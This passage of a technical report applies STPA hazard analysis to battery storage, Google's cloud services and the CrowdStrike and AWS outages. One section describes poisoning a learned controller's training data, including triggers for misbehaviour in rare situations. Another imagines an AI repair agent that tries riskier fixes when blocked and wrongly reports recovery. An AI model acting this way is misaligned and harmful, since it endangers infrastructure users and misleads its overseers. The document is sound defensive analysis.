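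### Where STPA-Sec gives analysts too little help

In *Limitation and improvement of STPA-Sec for safety and security co-analysis* (2016), Schmittner, Ma and Puschner tried STPA-Sec on the battery management system of a hybrid car, the electronics that keep the battery's cells within safe limits. According to Yu et al., they found that the method gives no guidance on deliberate causes, leaves out data exchanges not directly connected to the control process, and cannot cover properties such as confidentiality.

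The complaint about deliberate causes concerns step 4. Most engineers know how meters and radio links fail, so in a safety analysis they can go round the control loop asking what might break. Someone without security training has no comparable knowledge of what an attacker might do. A useful scenario would have to cover the attacker's aim, abilities and points of access to the system, and the four types of unsafe control action do not prompt for any of these.

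Yu et al. illustrate the problem with data using a water cooling system whose controller can give the command "increase the water flow". An STPA-Sec analyst asks when that command would be dangerous, but the method does not direct the analyst to the channel that carries it. This criticism is slightly unfair to STPA, because step 4 in the handbook includes commands that arrive late or altered. A fairer criticism is that analysts using the method have to work out for themselves which channels exist.

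Confidentiality is the more serious gap. The battery site collects the transformer's load every few minutes, and on a small network those readings can show when a shop is empty or a factory has stopped work. Copying them changes no command or feedback, so the transformer stays within its limit and the control diagram stays the same.

Leveson (2020) partly answers this by arguing for a single definition that covers both safety and security. She also wants security staff to look beyond protecting information and keeping intruders out. Since STPA lets stakeholders name their own losses, analysts can add "customers' private data becomes public" to the battery's list. Yu et al. therefore take too narrow a view when they treat STPA-Sec as suited only to security problems that affect safety. But adding the loss only helps with step 1. In step 2, analysts draw commands and feedback, and a stolen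 copy of the data is neither, so the diagram has no arrow for it.

Yu et al. respond with STPA-DFSec, which keeps the four steps but builds the diagram from data flows. It also gives analysts a starting list of losses: life, physical property, the environment, and non-physical property such as sensitive information or reputation. Torkildson, Li and Johnsen had already suggested combining STPA-Sec with a data-flow diagram, which they made by turning each arrow in the control diagram into a data channel. Yu et al. object that a diagram made this way omits any data outside the control loop. On the battery's network, the omitted data would include the customer records in the owner's billing system.

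They applied STPA-Sec and their own method, STPA-DFSec, to the same digital car key system and concluded that STPA-DFSec identifies information problems more directly. The result is believable, since they designed the diagram for that purpose, but the same team ran both analyses and knew what it hoped to find. They also suggest using their method alongside other forms of STPA, which seems right for a power network, because a map of data flows would help to protect customers' records but add little to the analysis of an overloaded transformer.

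### STPA-SafeSec and the equipment behind the arrows

An ordinary control diagram deliberately omits equipment, which keeps it readable but hides the places an attacker could reach. Friedberg, McLaughlin and colleagues (2017) add the equipment back as a second layer in *STPA-SafeSec*. They consider older methods a poor fit for the power grids and water networks they had in mind. One such method is HAZOP (Hazard and Operability study), which examines deviations from a plant's intended operation.

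The analysis starts like any other STPA, with losses, hazards, constraints and hazardous control actions. Analysts then map each part of the control diagram onto the devices and networks that carry it out. For each device they go through a list of general threats, such as a delayed message, and write security constraints that rule these out. Finally, they combine the results into hazard scenarios that show how a weakness in one device could lead to a loss.

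For the battery, part of the second layer would look like this:

| Arrow in the control diagram | Equipment that carries it | Security constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Stored energy, from battery to program | Battery electronics, site computer | Nobody can change a reading between the battery and the program |
| Order to discharge, from control room to program | Control room computer, mobile network, site computer | Orders arrive within a set time, and only from the control room |
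| New version, from supplier to program | Supplier's server, internet, site computer | Only versions that the network operator has approved can run |

The site computer appears in every row. If the monitor also runs on it, one compromised machine can give the program false readings, block the control room's orders and disable the monitor that was meant to detect both. The control diagram doesn't show this because it draws the program and the monitor as separate boxes. The remedy is to run the monitor on its own hardware with its own connection to the meters.

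Friedberg and colleagues demonstrated the method on a microgrid, a local network that can disconnect from the main grid and run on its own generators. A microgrid suits the purpose because it depends heavily on timely measurements. Before it reconnects, its alternating voltage has to be in step with the main grid's, or the sudden surge can damage equipment. As an illustration with invented numbers, let the microgrid run at 50.1 Hz and the main grid at 50 Hz. The two drift apart by:

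0.1 × 360° = 36° every second

If the switch may close only when they are within 10° of each other, a measurement that showed them exactly in step is out of date after:

10° ÷ 36° per second ≈ 0.28 seconds

A congested network or a person can delay a measurement that long. STPA identifies the hazard and the late feedback. The second layer identifies which device or cable could cause the delay and adds a constraint specific enough for an engineer to test: the switch must not close on a measurement older than a quarter of a second.

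This link from a device to a physical consequence is the method's main benefit for a utility. Security teams usually know of far more weaknesses than they can repair, and they can use the mapping to see which ones could lead to an overload or a damaged generator. However, the mapping has to wait until engineers have chosen the equipment, so teams lose some of the advantage of starting STPA early. There is little independent evidence for the method. Smith and colleagues used STPA-SafeSec in their voltage-control study, but Paul Smith had helped develop it.

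### Later variants, and trials in industry

Much of the later work tries to give analysts the list of deliberate causes that Schmittner and his colleagues found missing. Berger's guide covers several attempts, including two that combine STPA with STRIDE, Microsoft's checklist of threat types. She recommends one of them, the STPA-Extension, to beginners because it changes the basic steps very little and concentrates on field equipment, whereas STPA-DFSec concentrates on information.

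The STPA-Extension adds two types of unsafe control action: a command whose value is too high or too low, and a command that the receiver does not follow. The handbook already covers both, the first as part of a command's context and the second in step 4, so these are mostly reminders. The bigger change comes in step 4. For the battery's afternoon sale, an analyst would work through it like this:

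1. Choose a general cause from a list of four, here "feedback wrong".
2. List the components involved: the battery's electronics, the site computer and the program.
3. Ask how each could go wrong. The electronics could report too much energy.
4. Find the reasons and label each one accidental or intentional. Ageing cells are accidental, and an altered setting is intentional.

The labels make it obvious when a team has filled in one column and left the other empty. The procedure also moves back towards examining components one at a time, which STPA was meant to avoid. If analysts begin with the third item, they could miss a scenario in which every component works.

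Another variant, presented by the International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE, 2021), divides STPA-Sec into conceptual, architectural and design analysis, so that a team can start writing security requirements while the system is still a concept. *A formal methodology, based on STPA and leveraging Event-B* is aimed at critical infrastructure. It combines a modified STPA with a model of the adversary and with Event-B, a mathematical notation in which engineers can check whether a design obeys its rules. Temple and colleagues, whom Berger also lists, add estimates of likelihood and severity. Likelihood is hard to estimate for attacks, because a weakness that nobody has exploited in ten years may be widely exploited the week after somebody publishes it.

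Few of the trials of STPA-Sec took place in utilities. Yu et al. list applications to a planned space system, a small reconnaissance drone, driverless mining equipment and software updates for cars. The trial closest to a power network is by Khan, Madnick and Moulton, who looked for vulnerabilities in the gas turbine of a central utilities plant, which supplies a whole site with power. These trials show that analysts can apply the method and get results, but not how many of the weaknesses a competent security team would have found without it, or whether the resulting constraints would have stopped a real intruder.

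### How somebody could mislead a learned controller

A machine-learning component is vulnerable to everything described so far, and each stage of the supplier's retraining loop gives an attacker another place to interfere. For most of these attacks, a similar fault can also occur by accident.

| What somebody does | Place in the control loop | Accidental twin | Constraint that limits the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
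| Tampers with training data | Feedback to the supplier | A meter that reads low in cold weather | The winter reserve never falls below 2 MWh, whatever the forecast |
| Feeds the program misleading inputs | Feedback to the program | A faulty sensor, or an unusual evening | The monitor checks each command using readings from a separate source |
| Alters a model update | The supplier's command to the program | A version trained only on summer data | The site runs only versions that the network operator has tested and approved |

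#### Tampered training data

Suppose somebody edits the supplier's stored records so that every cold evening's peak appears as 4.2 MW instead of 5 MW. The retrained program learns to keep very little:

(4.2 − 4) MW × 2 h = 0.4 MWh

The monitor ought to catch this. But if the forecast it uses comes from a model trained on the same records, that model also predicts 4.2 MW, and the monitor requires only:

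(4.2 + 0.5 − 4) MW × 2 h = 1.4 MWh

With 1.4 MWh in the battery at six, the supply lasts until 7:24. The supplier's tests don't reveal the problem if they also use the edited records.

A floor under the reserve limits the damage. On winter evenings the monitor would use the forecast to raise the reserve above 2 MWh but never to lower it below that figure. The 2 MWh comes from the step 3 calculation, which the network operator can check against its own transformer records, so an intruder at the supplier cannot change it. On a mild day the floor means that the owner sells 1 MWh in the evening that could have gone in the afternoon, which costs:

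1 MWh × (€300 − €200) = €100

That costs half as much as assuming a 5 MW peak plus the margin every winter evening. The floor includes no margin, so although it protects against a false forecast on an ordinary cold evening, it falls short if customers use 5.5 MW.

The floor is still needed even with better testing. Trying each new version on the operator's own records of winter evenings would expose the program that keeps 0.4 MWh. However, tampered data can also teach a program to misbehave only in one rare situation, which a test will miss unless it includes that situation. The floor works even if nobody has identified the situation.

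#### Misleading inputs

A false reading can deceive any controller, learned or not. With a learned one there is the further danger that a slightly wrong reading produces a very wrong command. The monitor's formula is easy to check for this. If the load forecast is 0.1 MW too low, the required reserve falls by:

0.1 MW × 2 h = 0.2 MWh

The error in the result is always proportional to the error in the input, so engineers can choose a margin to cover it. They can't assume this of a neural network unless someone has proved a limit for that particular network. It may behave sensibly at 3.00 MW and 3.10 MW but sell everything at 3.05 MW. An attacker has an incentive to look for such inputs, which might never occur by chance.

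Analysts could easily overlook the price as an input, because it is neither a command nor feedback. A false price of €2,000 would push the program towards selling. The monitor does not use the price, so the reserve stays unchanged and the owner loses some income. The case is harder when hundreds of home batteries follow the same price, but the random wait before each battery switches helps against a false price as well as a genuine one.

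#### A compromised update

An engineer who suspects that someone has altered a hand-written program can compare it with the approved version and read the lines that differ. Retraining a neural network changes nearly every weight, so comparing two releases shows thousands of differences that a reader cannot interpret. The site therefore has to rely on knowing where a version came from and how it performed in tests.

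A machine-learning component in a control system needs both a digital signature and testing by the operator. The signature shows that the file came from the supplier and that nobody changed it on the way, but a version trained on tampered records would also carry a valid signature. Tests can catch the bad training, but they can't protect against someone swapping the file afterwards. The constraint is therefore that the version running at the site must be identical to the one that passed the operator's tests. The backup version also needs a record of when it was last known to be good, because an intruder may have been at work for months before anyone notices. Logs of the program's inputs and outputs, which government guidance on AI in operational technology already recommends, would help to show when the tampering began.

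### When the safety system is the target

All of these constraints depend on the monitor, which makes it an attractive target. In 2017, intruders at an industrial plant in Saudi Arabia broke into the safety controllers, which exist only to shut the process down when it becomes dangerous. They apparently gave themselves away with a mistake that set off the controllers' integrity checks. The attack took considerable skill and time, and the intruders would have had little reason to disable a safety system except to prepare for something worse.

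The worst case for the battery is an intruder who controls both the program and the monitor. During the evening peak they could order the battery to charge at 2 MW, and the transformer would have to carry:

5 + 2 = 7 MW

Only the transformer's protective equipment is left at that point. If it disconnects the transformer, customers would lose power, but the supply could return within hours, whereas replacing a ruined transformer might take weeks. So the last constraint is that nobody can change the protective equipment's settings through any network that the battery, its owner or its supplier uses. Engineers then have to drive to the substation to adjust the settings, which will be inconvenient each time for network operators used to making such changes from a desk.

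## Finding hazards before outages in cloud services

Engineers make nearly every change to a large cloud service from a desk, and a single change can reach servers around the world within seconds. Google first tried STPA in 2020. Its engineers already kept failures rare through site reliability engineering (SRE), but they had no good way to deal with losses that must never happen.

### Losses without an error budget

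A Google team sets a target for its service, for example that 99.9% of requests succeed. The remaining 0.1% is its error budget. For a service with a million requests a day, the budget for a month is:

30 × 1,000,000 × 0.1% = 30,000 failed requests

A team can release new features as fast as it likes until it uses up its error budget, and then it has to stop until the budget resets. Jeffrey Snover, a senior Google engineer, explains in Google's 2025 podcast *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein* that this balances reliability against innovation. But no company can set an acceptable monthly number of privacy breaches or lost files. A budget of zero would forbid every release, because every release carries some risk.

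Tim Falzone and Ben Treynor Sloss, who wrote the USENIX article on Google's use of STAMP, add that the targets normally apply to single components. Google's engineers also learn from reports on past outages, but they have fewer reports to learn from as they get better at preventing outages. In another USENIX article, an editor of the 2016 book on SRE writes that the targets are hard to use where success can't be judged with a simple yes or no.

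Software engineers usually draw a system as a dataflow diagram, with boxes for programs and arrows for the data passed between them. Holthaus shows one with 33 boxes in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* and calls it simple by Google's standards. The arrows do not distinguish commands from feedback, so a reader cannot tell which programs control which. Control structures, which separate the two, typically have 10 to 15 boxes at Google. One with only four boxes was enough to show that a controller lacked the information it needed to make decisions.

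### The quota that shrank

Google's internal services have computing allowances called quotas, and a program called the quota rightsizer trims unused quota. In 2021 the rightsizer received a figure that understated a critical service's usage, and it calculated a new quota far below what the service was using. The cut was set to take effect several weeks later so that someone could step in if it was wrong, but nobody received notice of it. When the cut took effect, it caused a significant outage.

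The unsafe control action is "the rightsizer reduces a service's quota below what the service needs". Step 4 of STPA then raises a question about each part of the loop:

| Part of the loop | In the quota system | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | The rightsizer | Why would it cut too far when its usage figure is right? |
| Feedback | A usage figure that several data collectors help to produce | How could the figure be too low? |
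| Path of the command | The order to change the quota | How could the order fail to arrive? |
| Controlled process | The quota system, which applies the limits | How could it misapply a correct order? |

The second question leads to the accident. Google's engineers had worked hard on the rule for adjusting quotas but understood the complicated usage calculation less well. Falzone and Treynor Sloss report that this imbalance is common, and that the fixes involved redesigning parts of the system that had seemed unrelated to the rightsizer.

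The waiting period needs its own control loop. Its controllers are the engineers who could cancel a cut, and their unsafe control action is "engineers do not cancel a pending cut that would leave a service short". Examining their feedback shows why this could happen, because they had none. Holthaus describes what appears to be the same outage, with a delay of 30 days, and says that indicators of the pending change existed but no engineer was monitoring them.

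Some invented numbers show what a different precaution might have done. Suppose a service uses 1,000 processors and has a quota of 1,200, the rightsizer allows 20% above measured usage, and the faulty figure is 100. The new quota is:

100 × 1.2 = 120 processors

The service then has 12% of what it needs. If a rule limited the rightsizer to cutting at most a fifth at a time, the first cut would leave 960 processors, 4% too few. Users might notice some slow responses, and engineers would have a reason to look at the quota before the next cut. Unlike a notice, the limit works even if nobody reads messages, but the rightsizer would take longer to recover capacity that services really don't need.

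Google's public report on a large outage in December 2020 describes the same mechanism. According to SecurityWeek, an old quota system that engineers had left partly in place reported the usage of the User ID Service as zero. After a grace period, automatic tools cut the service's quota. Google had safety checks against unintended quota changes, but they didn't cover a reported load of zero for a single service. Falzone and Treynor Sloss date their case to 2021 and do not name the service, so these may be two separate incidents.

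They also do not say whether anyone had analysed the rightsizer before its outage. The feedback question is obvious in hindsight, but a team asking it in 2020 would have had many other quota scenarios to consider. Still, the four questions are short and general enough that a team could have found this scenario without knowing the outage would happen.

### A parade that Google Maps might have missed

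The best documented case at Google in which the analysis came first is a planned system for showing road closures on Google Maps. *STPA for Software Systems* (Klein, Holthaus and Barroso, 2025) describes the case step by step. An outside supplier sends a file listing every closed road. The system compares it with the previous file and sends the differences to the map, adding new closures and deleting those no longer listed.

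They defined the hazard as Google Maps being out of sync with the supplier's closures. The controller is the program that compares the files, and the unsafe control action is that it does not create a closure that is in the file but missing from the map. The team then asked how this could happen:

1. The second file adds a closure on 25th Street. The program finds the difference and sends it to the map, but the update does not get through.
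2. The third file also lists 25th Street. The program compares it with the second file, finds no difference, and sends nothing.
3. The map shows the street as open for as long as the closure lasts, and drivers follow their directions into, say, a parade.

In the program's process model, the previous file matched the map. In the new design, the program receives the list of closures from the map itself, so it can find any that are missing.

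Klein and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they say that no component failed in this scenario, because something has to stop the first update. In the podcast, Theo Klein, an engineer on Google Maps, gives the example of a request that fails on every retry. An engineer using an older method might have found the same flaw by asking what happens if an update fails. An engineer using STPA starts from the missing closure instead, so they would also find causes in which every update succeeds, such as someone manually deleting a closure from the map.

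### Cost and yield, by Google's own count

The road-closure analysis took five engineers a total of 26 or 27 hours, depending on the account, and found seven design flaws. That is under four hours per flaw, including the time to rewrite the design document. The developers had agreed to a first session of an hour and a half, which found three flaws, and they then asked for more sessions. Reviewers had already approved the design, so the analysis found flaws that an ordinary review had missed. But five people who spend a total of 26 hours on any approved design will probably find something, and no second team spent the same time on this one using another method for comparison.

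The other figures also come from Google's staff or their collaborators. Falzone and Treynor Sloss report "engineer-weeks" of work for each analysis and hundreds of scenarios across some of the company's most complex systems. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) cites a pilot study by Falzone and Thomas, in which two engineers worked part-time for five months and found defects whose early discovery "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". That judgement depended on knowing which incidents had happened. None of these results has a control group, and the number of scenarios is hard to interpret unless we know how many would have caused an outage.

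*STPA Hazard Analysis Practice* (Thomas, Klein and Holthaus, 2026) reports several cases in which STPA identified a critical flaw weeks before it led to a major outage. These cases are better evidence that the method finds real dangers than any count of scenarios, because the flaws did lead to outages. They also mean that Google knew about the flaws and did not fix them in time.

Google seldom completes an STPA. Klein says his colleagues usually do about 20% of one, because by then they have found so many problems that they stop to fix them. For road closures, they analysed roughly a fifth of the control structure. They rank scenarios mainly by the cost of preventing each one, and also by the number of ways it could occur, and they avoid estimating probabilities. Snover says that the MIT version, designed for things like nuclear plants, requires engineers to solve every problem, which is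 too expensive for commercial software.

This is a sensible way to find easy improvements, but it fits badly with the reason for adopting the method. If a privacy breach must never happen, the unexamined 80% matters as much as the rest. An analyst could do a partial analysis for losses that an error budget allows and a full one for the few commands that could expose or destroy users' data. Even a full analysis can find problems but cannot prove that none exist, a warning from Leveson that software engineer Lorin Hochstein quotes in Surfing Complexity's *Safe by design?* (2020).

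### Teaching the method to software engineers

Google began training in 2021 with a class of 40. Instructors used examples from other industries, such as the Mars Polar Lander. Trainees found these interesting but saw no obvious connection to software. The instructors then ran a two-day workshop on only the control structure. Each of the seven participants brought a different system, and the instructors struggled to learn enough about each to help. Choosing the right level of detail for the diagram was also hard to teach in two days.

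A later three-day workshop covered all four steps with a real Google example. Registration filled within days, but only about half of the registrants came. Most attendees liked it but did not try STPA on their own systems. Google has since added 30- and 60-minute tutorials, and Holthaus describes plans for short recordings with homework, so engineers would start an analysis while they learn. Outside the company, Google's engineers taught the method at a USENIX conference and at MIT in March 2026, and the second edition of the SRE book will include a chapter on STPA and CAST.

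The teaching record suggests that the hours reported for road closures understate the effort required, because they leave out the years it took to train people like Klein. Experienced facilitators are scarce, and the method seems to depend on them. In *Quality Control for Real-World STPA*, Thomas and Young (2026) advise organisations to consider working with one. For high-consequence projects, they would require certified practitioners and formal sign-off by a lead STPA engineer.

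A hazard analysis can take little of any one person's time. In *STPA for program management* (2025), two facilitators and a program's owner met for about an hour a week over four months to analyse how a company, apparently Google, selects training material on generative AI. The three of them spent about 50 hours in total.

### How software differs from a plant

The battery's transformer has a fixed limit of 4 MW, set by the heat it can withstand. A cloud service's quota is a number in a database, and the service's real need changes with traffic and can jump with any new release. An analyst can still write the constraint that the quota must exceed the need, but no manufacturer's rating supplies a figure for that need.

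Software also lacks the delays of a physical process. A transformer takes time to overheat, but on 12 June 2025 an invalid automatic quota update went out worldwide and made Google's systems reject customers' requests. The outage lasted three hours, according to Google's account, reproduced in TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage* (2025). Some customers ran their monitoring on Google's cloud and lost it too, according to a later Google statement reproduced by Ventrata, so they had no feedback about why their services had stopped. Google promised to roll out such data in stages and to let requests through when the quota check itself fails. If nobody had run an STPA on that system, the outage shows how much Google still has to analyze after several years. If somebody had, the outage is evidence against the method.

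Google's teams also define hazards differently from Leveson. Hochstein reports in *Thoughts on STAMP* (Surfing Complexity, 2020) that Leveson considers software a list of instructions that cannot hurt anyone, so a state of the software is never itself a hazard. Google's teams write hazards such as "Google Maps is out of sync", which describes the contents of a database. That works when the loss is users' trust, but "drivers receive directions onto a closed road" would cover more causes, such as a phone using an old copy of a correct map.

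#### Constant change

Google's CAST analysis of a mistake on Google Maps shows how controls can weaken without anybody altering them. Barroso (2025), in *The Case of the Misnamed Cities*, describes how the company imported city names from the US Census. The names were right in 44 states and wrong in six, and puzzled users asked on Reddit why the word "balance" appeared next to some cities. The usual investigation found two root causes, inadequate checking tools and a poor choice of states to sample. Sampling was a weak safeguard anyway. If the staff had picked five states at random, the chance of missing all six bad ones would have been:

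(44 × 43 × 42 × 41 × 40) ÷ (50 × 49 × 48 × 47 × 46) ≈ 51%

The CAST analysis examined why the people involved had thought the data was good. The program managers assumed that the Census produced its data the same way for every state. They were doing this kind of import for the first time and did not know that the tool's default checks were unsuitable for it. When users complained, engineers restored the old data while program managers corrected names by hand, and the two fixes conflicted. Responsibilities had become unclear as the teams changed. Barroso also points out that the checks and response procedures had not kept up with the growing datasets.

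Barroso considers the lessons and recommendations from CAST much better than those from the usual method. But he made the comparison himself, and the CAST team had the earlier investigation to build on. He also says the usual method deals only with technical matters, although Falzone and Treynor Sloss say Google already asks its investigators to look for whole classes of incidents.

Hochstein doubts that a control structure can keep up with this kind of change. He argues that no group of engineers in his line of work knows enough to draw all the control loops that exist at any moment. In his view, an analysis would be useful and find some hazards, but people would still have to cope with surprises. He was writing before Google published its results and had not used STPA himself. A diagram of 10 to 15 boxes partly avoids this problem because it records responsibilities, which change less often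 than code. However often developers rewrite the road-closure program, it will need information about what is on the map. But responsibilities had also shifted at Google Maps, so somebody has to redraw the diagram when teams reorganise as well as when the software changes.

Hochstein also objects that STAMP treats people too simply, as controllers with a rule and a process model, and leaves out workarounds and pressure to deliver. Thomas and colleagues partly answer this. In one of their scenarios, an engineer sees errors but does not restore the previous version because the company values new releases more. In another, an engineer has repaired a service by hand in an emergency. The release system detects that the service no longer matches its records and blocks the return to the old version to avoid overwriting the repair. An analyst who knows about such a workaround can include it, but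 Hochstein's concern is mainly with workarounds that designers don't know about.

The pace of change may be increasing. In *Life comes at you fast*, on Surfing Complexity, Hochstein suggests that language models that write code have not yet improved software's reliability the way they have improved programmers' output. He bases this impression on a few incidents, but if it is right, control diagrams will go out of date sooner.

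### Users outside Google

Hochstein names Akamai, which delivers web content for other companies, as an earlier user, and says the company has put its STAMP materials online. Codethink, a British software firm, uses STPA for systems such as automated driving, according to Albertella.

The consultancy Accenture has applied STPA to online shopping. Venkataraman, Vijayaraghavan and colleagues (2025), in *Application of STPA in Distributed Digital Infrastructure*, list findings that other techniques had missed. For example, tests that deliberately break parts of the system had confirmed that it recovered, but not that it switched to a backup site in a safe order. They report 32% faster recovery from incidents and 66% fewer incidents linked to configuration, but give no baseline or time period, so the percentages are little help to anyone deciding whether to adopt the method.

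One of their constraints is that the system must add servers within 30 seconds of passing 70% of its processing capacity. At 70%, the existing servers can take on:

100 ÷ 70 ≈ 1.43 times the current load

The constraint therefore protects the shop only if traffic grows by less than 43% in those 30 seconds. A flash sale could easily exceed that. Venkataraman and colleagues found flawed assumptions in the thresholds for adding servers. An engineer could record the 43% limit as an assumption to check before each sale.

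### AI agents that repair services

Automatic tools already scale services and change quotas, mostly by fixed rules. Learned models work alongside them, and Venkataraman and colleagues found that a fraud-detection model was not adapting to new kinds of fraud because nobody had provided the feedback it needed. Cloud companies have also begun to offer AI agents that diagnose faults and propose or carry out repairs. Microsoft announced one for its Azure cloud in 2025. Readers can't tell from such announcements how many customers let an agent act without a person's approval. In the Google analyses described here, the controllers are people or ordinary programs.

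However, Thomas and colleagues' main exercise is easy to adapt. Its unsafe control action is that an engineer does not roll a service back to its previous version while the current version is harming users. The last column of this table replaces the engineer with a hypothetical agent.

| Part of the loop | Engineer | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | Doubts that the rollback will work | Blames a rise in traffic, the usual cause in its training data |
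| Feedback | Monitoring misses the errors that users see | The same, and no colleague mentions the complaints |
| Path of the command | A freeze on changes blocks the rollback | The same, and the agent tries riskier repairs instead |
| Controlled process | The old version needs a database that no longer exists | The agent takes "request accepted" as proof that the service has recovered |

Most of the causes are the same for both, so a company can remove many of them before it buys an agent. The rest come from the agent's own choices, and as with the battery's program, analysts cannot read the rule behind those choices.

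Rolling back can itself be dangerous, for example when the old version has a security flaw or cannot read the current database. A run-time monitor could check a list for both problems before allowing the rollback. It could also make the agent start with 1% of the servers, then 10%, as Google's engineers do, and block the agent while a person is working on the same service. That last rule would have prevented the conflicting fixes to the city names.

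A limit on each agent is not enough if many agents depend on the same monitoring, as with the home batteries that follow one price. Suppose 500 services each have an agent, and the shared monitoring falsely reports errors in every service. All 500 agents could roll back their services within minutes, undoing weeks of changes, including security fixes. A limit on the whole group, such as ten automatic rollbacks an hour, would reduce the damage. It would also slow the response to a real fault that affects all 500 services, so an engineer needs the authority to lift it.

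Requiring approval for every action would remove much of the agent's speed advantage. A company could instead divide actions by whether they can be undone. A mistaken rollback of one service causes some failed requests, which an error budget can cover. An error budget can't cover deleting data or changing who can read it, so those commands should wait for a person who is notified and has time to refuse.

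## Reading IT outage reports as failures of control

Companies that run large computer services publish reports on some of their worst outages. An outsider can use such a report to draw a control structure and list unsafe control actions, which is enough for the early steps of CAST. The security company CrowdStrike and the cloud provider Amazon Web Services (AWS) have both published detailed reports on outages that disrupted services around the world. Neither report contains a control analysis. The unsafe control actions and extra constraints given here are interpretations of the reports and do not come from a published STAMP or CAST study.

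### CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024

CrowdStrike's "sensor" is a program that runs on customers' computers and looks for signs of attack. It works inside the core of Windows, so an error in it can crash the whole machine. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two ways of updating the sensor, which had very different controls at the time:

| | New version of the sensor | New detection patterns |
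|---|---|---|
| Contents | Program code, and learned models that detect attacks | Data on which behaviour to look for |
| Release | CrowdStrike's own computers, then early adopters, then everyone | No stages |
| Customer's choice | Take the latest version, or stay one or two behind | No comparable choice |

At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike released two sets of patterns meant to collect information about possible new attack techniques. One of them made Windows crash. The company withdrew it at 05:27, after 78 minutes. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* gives Microsoft's estimate that the update hit about 8.5 million devices, under 1% of all Windows machines. On average, that is:

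8,500,000 ÷ 78 ≈ 109,000 computers a minute

Hospitals cancelled operations, airlines grounded planes and some emergency call centres lost service for several hours, according to Communications of the ACM.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between a definitions file, which listed 21 inputs for the type of pattern involved, and the sensor's code, which supplied only 20. The validator, a program that checks patterns before release, used the count in the definitions file. Its process model therefore included an input that did not exist, and it passed the faulty patterns. When the sensor tried to read the 21st input, it read past the end of its list and Windows crashed.

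The mismatch dated from a sensor version released in February. It caused no harm at first because the tests and the first four sets of patterns accepted any value for the 21st input, so the sensor never tried to read it. CrowdStrike says it trusted the July patterns because of a stress test in March, the validator's checks and the earlier successful releases. But the earlier releases were no evidence that patterns using the 21st input would work.

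The control structure contains at least three unsafe control actions:

- The release system sends patterns to sensors that do not supply every input the patterns use.
- The release system sends patterns to all customers before a small group of computers has run them.
- CrowdStrike withdraws faulty patterns after computers have already loaded them.

The third could not help a computer that had already crashed. Ten days later, CrowdStrike reported that about 99% of its Windows sensors were back online.

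Only CrowdStrike could have stopped the release. A customer that had chosen to stay a version behind still received the patterns, and avoided the crash only if its sensor was older than the February version. A hospital running the sensor was in much the same position as the utility whose forecast supplier can install a new model overnight.

CrowdStrike blames the outage on the mismatched numbers combined with a missing check inside the sensor and a missing test. By August 2024 it had corrected the first two and begun to test every field and every new set of patterns. It also introduced staged releases, let customers choose when and where to install patterns, and hired two outside firms to review the code. These measures at least partly address all three unsafe control actions. Analysing the outage as a failure of control suggests three more measures.

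A staged release should count missing reports as failures. CrowdStrike says it will gather data from each group of computers before releasing patterns to a larger one, but it does not explain how it treats computers that stop reporting. If 1,000 computers receive new patterns and 100 crash, the other 900 report that they are healthy, so a rule that looks only at the reports received would find nothing wrong.

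The sensor could recover by itself if it recorded that it was about to load new patterns. If the computer then crashed, the sensor would return to the old patterns at the next start. With this design, most customers would have seen one crash instead of a long outage. CrowdStrike did not list this among its remedies in August 2024. Engineers would also have to prevent attackers from removing new patterns by crashing the computer on purpose.

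The speed of release should depend on the harm from waiting. Staged release gives attackers more time, which is presumably why patterns had a faster route than code. But the July patterns only collected information, so a delay of several hours would have done little harm. CrowdStrike could reserve the fast route for patterns that block an attack already under way. The company stressed that it had sent out data, not code, and Dartmouth's *CrowdStrike Outage* also reports that new data put the receiving program into an unexpected state. The distinction doesn't affect the hazard, because either kind of update can crash a computer.

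### Amazon Web Services, 19 and 20 October 2025

DynamoDB is an AWS database that many other AWS services depend on. Programs find it through the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates its name into the numerical addresses of its servers. At 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October, the DNS record for DynamoDB in Northern Virginia lost all its addresses. The failure disrupted services including Zoom, Venmo, Snapchat and Reddit, according to University of Colorado Boulder's *AWS down* (2025).

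AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes the programs that manage the DNS record. A Planner checks the machines' health and capacity and regularly writes a new plan listing the addresses to use. Three Enactors, running in separate locations so that updates continue if one fails, copy the latest plan into DNS. Before applying a plan, an Enactor checks once that the plan is newer than the one in use. Afterward, it deletes plans much older than the one it applied.

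With invented plan numbers, the sequence was:

1. Enactor A picks up plan 100, confirms that it is newer than plan 99, and starts work. Unusually long delays hold it up.
2. The Planner carries on and reaches plan 120.
3. Enactor B applies plan 120 everywhere and begins deleting old plans.
4. Enactor A finally reaches DynamoDB's main record and replaces plan 120 with plan 100.
5. Enactor B's clean-up deletes plan 100, and the record is empty.

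The deletion also prevented any Enactor from applying another plan, so engineers had to repair the system by hand.

AWS calls the cause a latent race condition, a fault that appears only when separate programs' steps happen to fall in a particular order. Each Enactor followed its own rule correctly, but the way the programs shared one record was flawed. Enactor A's process model was right when the Enactor made its check and wrong by the time it acted, much like that of the solar inverter that corrects for a late voltage reading.

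| Controller | Unsafe control action | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Enactor A | Applies a plan after another Enactor has applied a newer one | Check the plan's age in the same step that writes it |
| Enactor B | Deletes a plan that a record is still using | Find out which plans are in use before deleting any |
| Every Enactor | Does not apply a new plan while the record is empty | An empty record must always accept a new plan |

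AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide. It promised to fix the race condition and add protections against applying incorrect plans before restarting them. It did not say whether those protections would also cover deletions like the one that emptied the record.

A constraint on the record itself would cover both. DNS could reject any change that left DynamoDB without addresses or removed more than, for example, a fifth of them at once, whichever program submitted it. An engineer would need the authority to lift the constraint because it would delay some necessary changes, as would a cap on how much Google's quota rightsizer can cut.

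#### Twelve more hours

The database itself was unavailable for less than three hours, but the outage lasted about fourteen and a half.

| Time (Pacific) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:48 p.m. | The record loses its addresses |
| 12:38 a.m. | Engineers trace the fault to DNS |
| 1:15 a.m. | Temporary fixes restore some internal services and tools |
| 2:25 a.m. | Engineers restore the record, but new virtual machines fail to start |
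| 5:28 a.m. | Virtual machines begin to start again |
| 6:52 a.m. | Monitoring detects load balancers taking healthy machines out of use |
| 9:36 a.m. | Engineers switch off part of the load balancers' automation |
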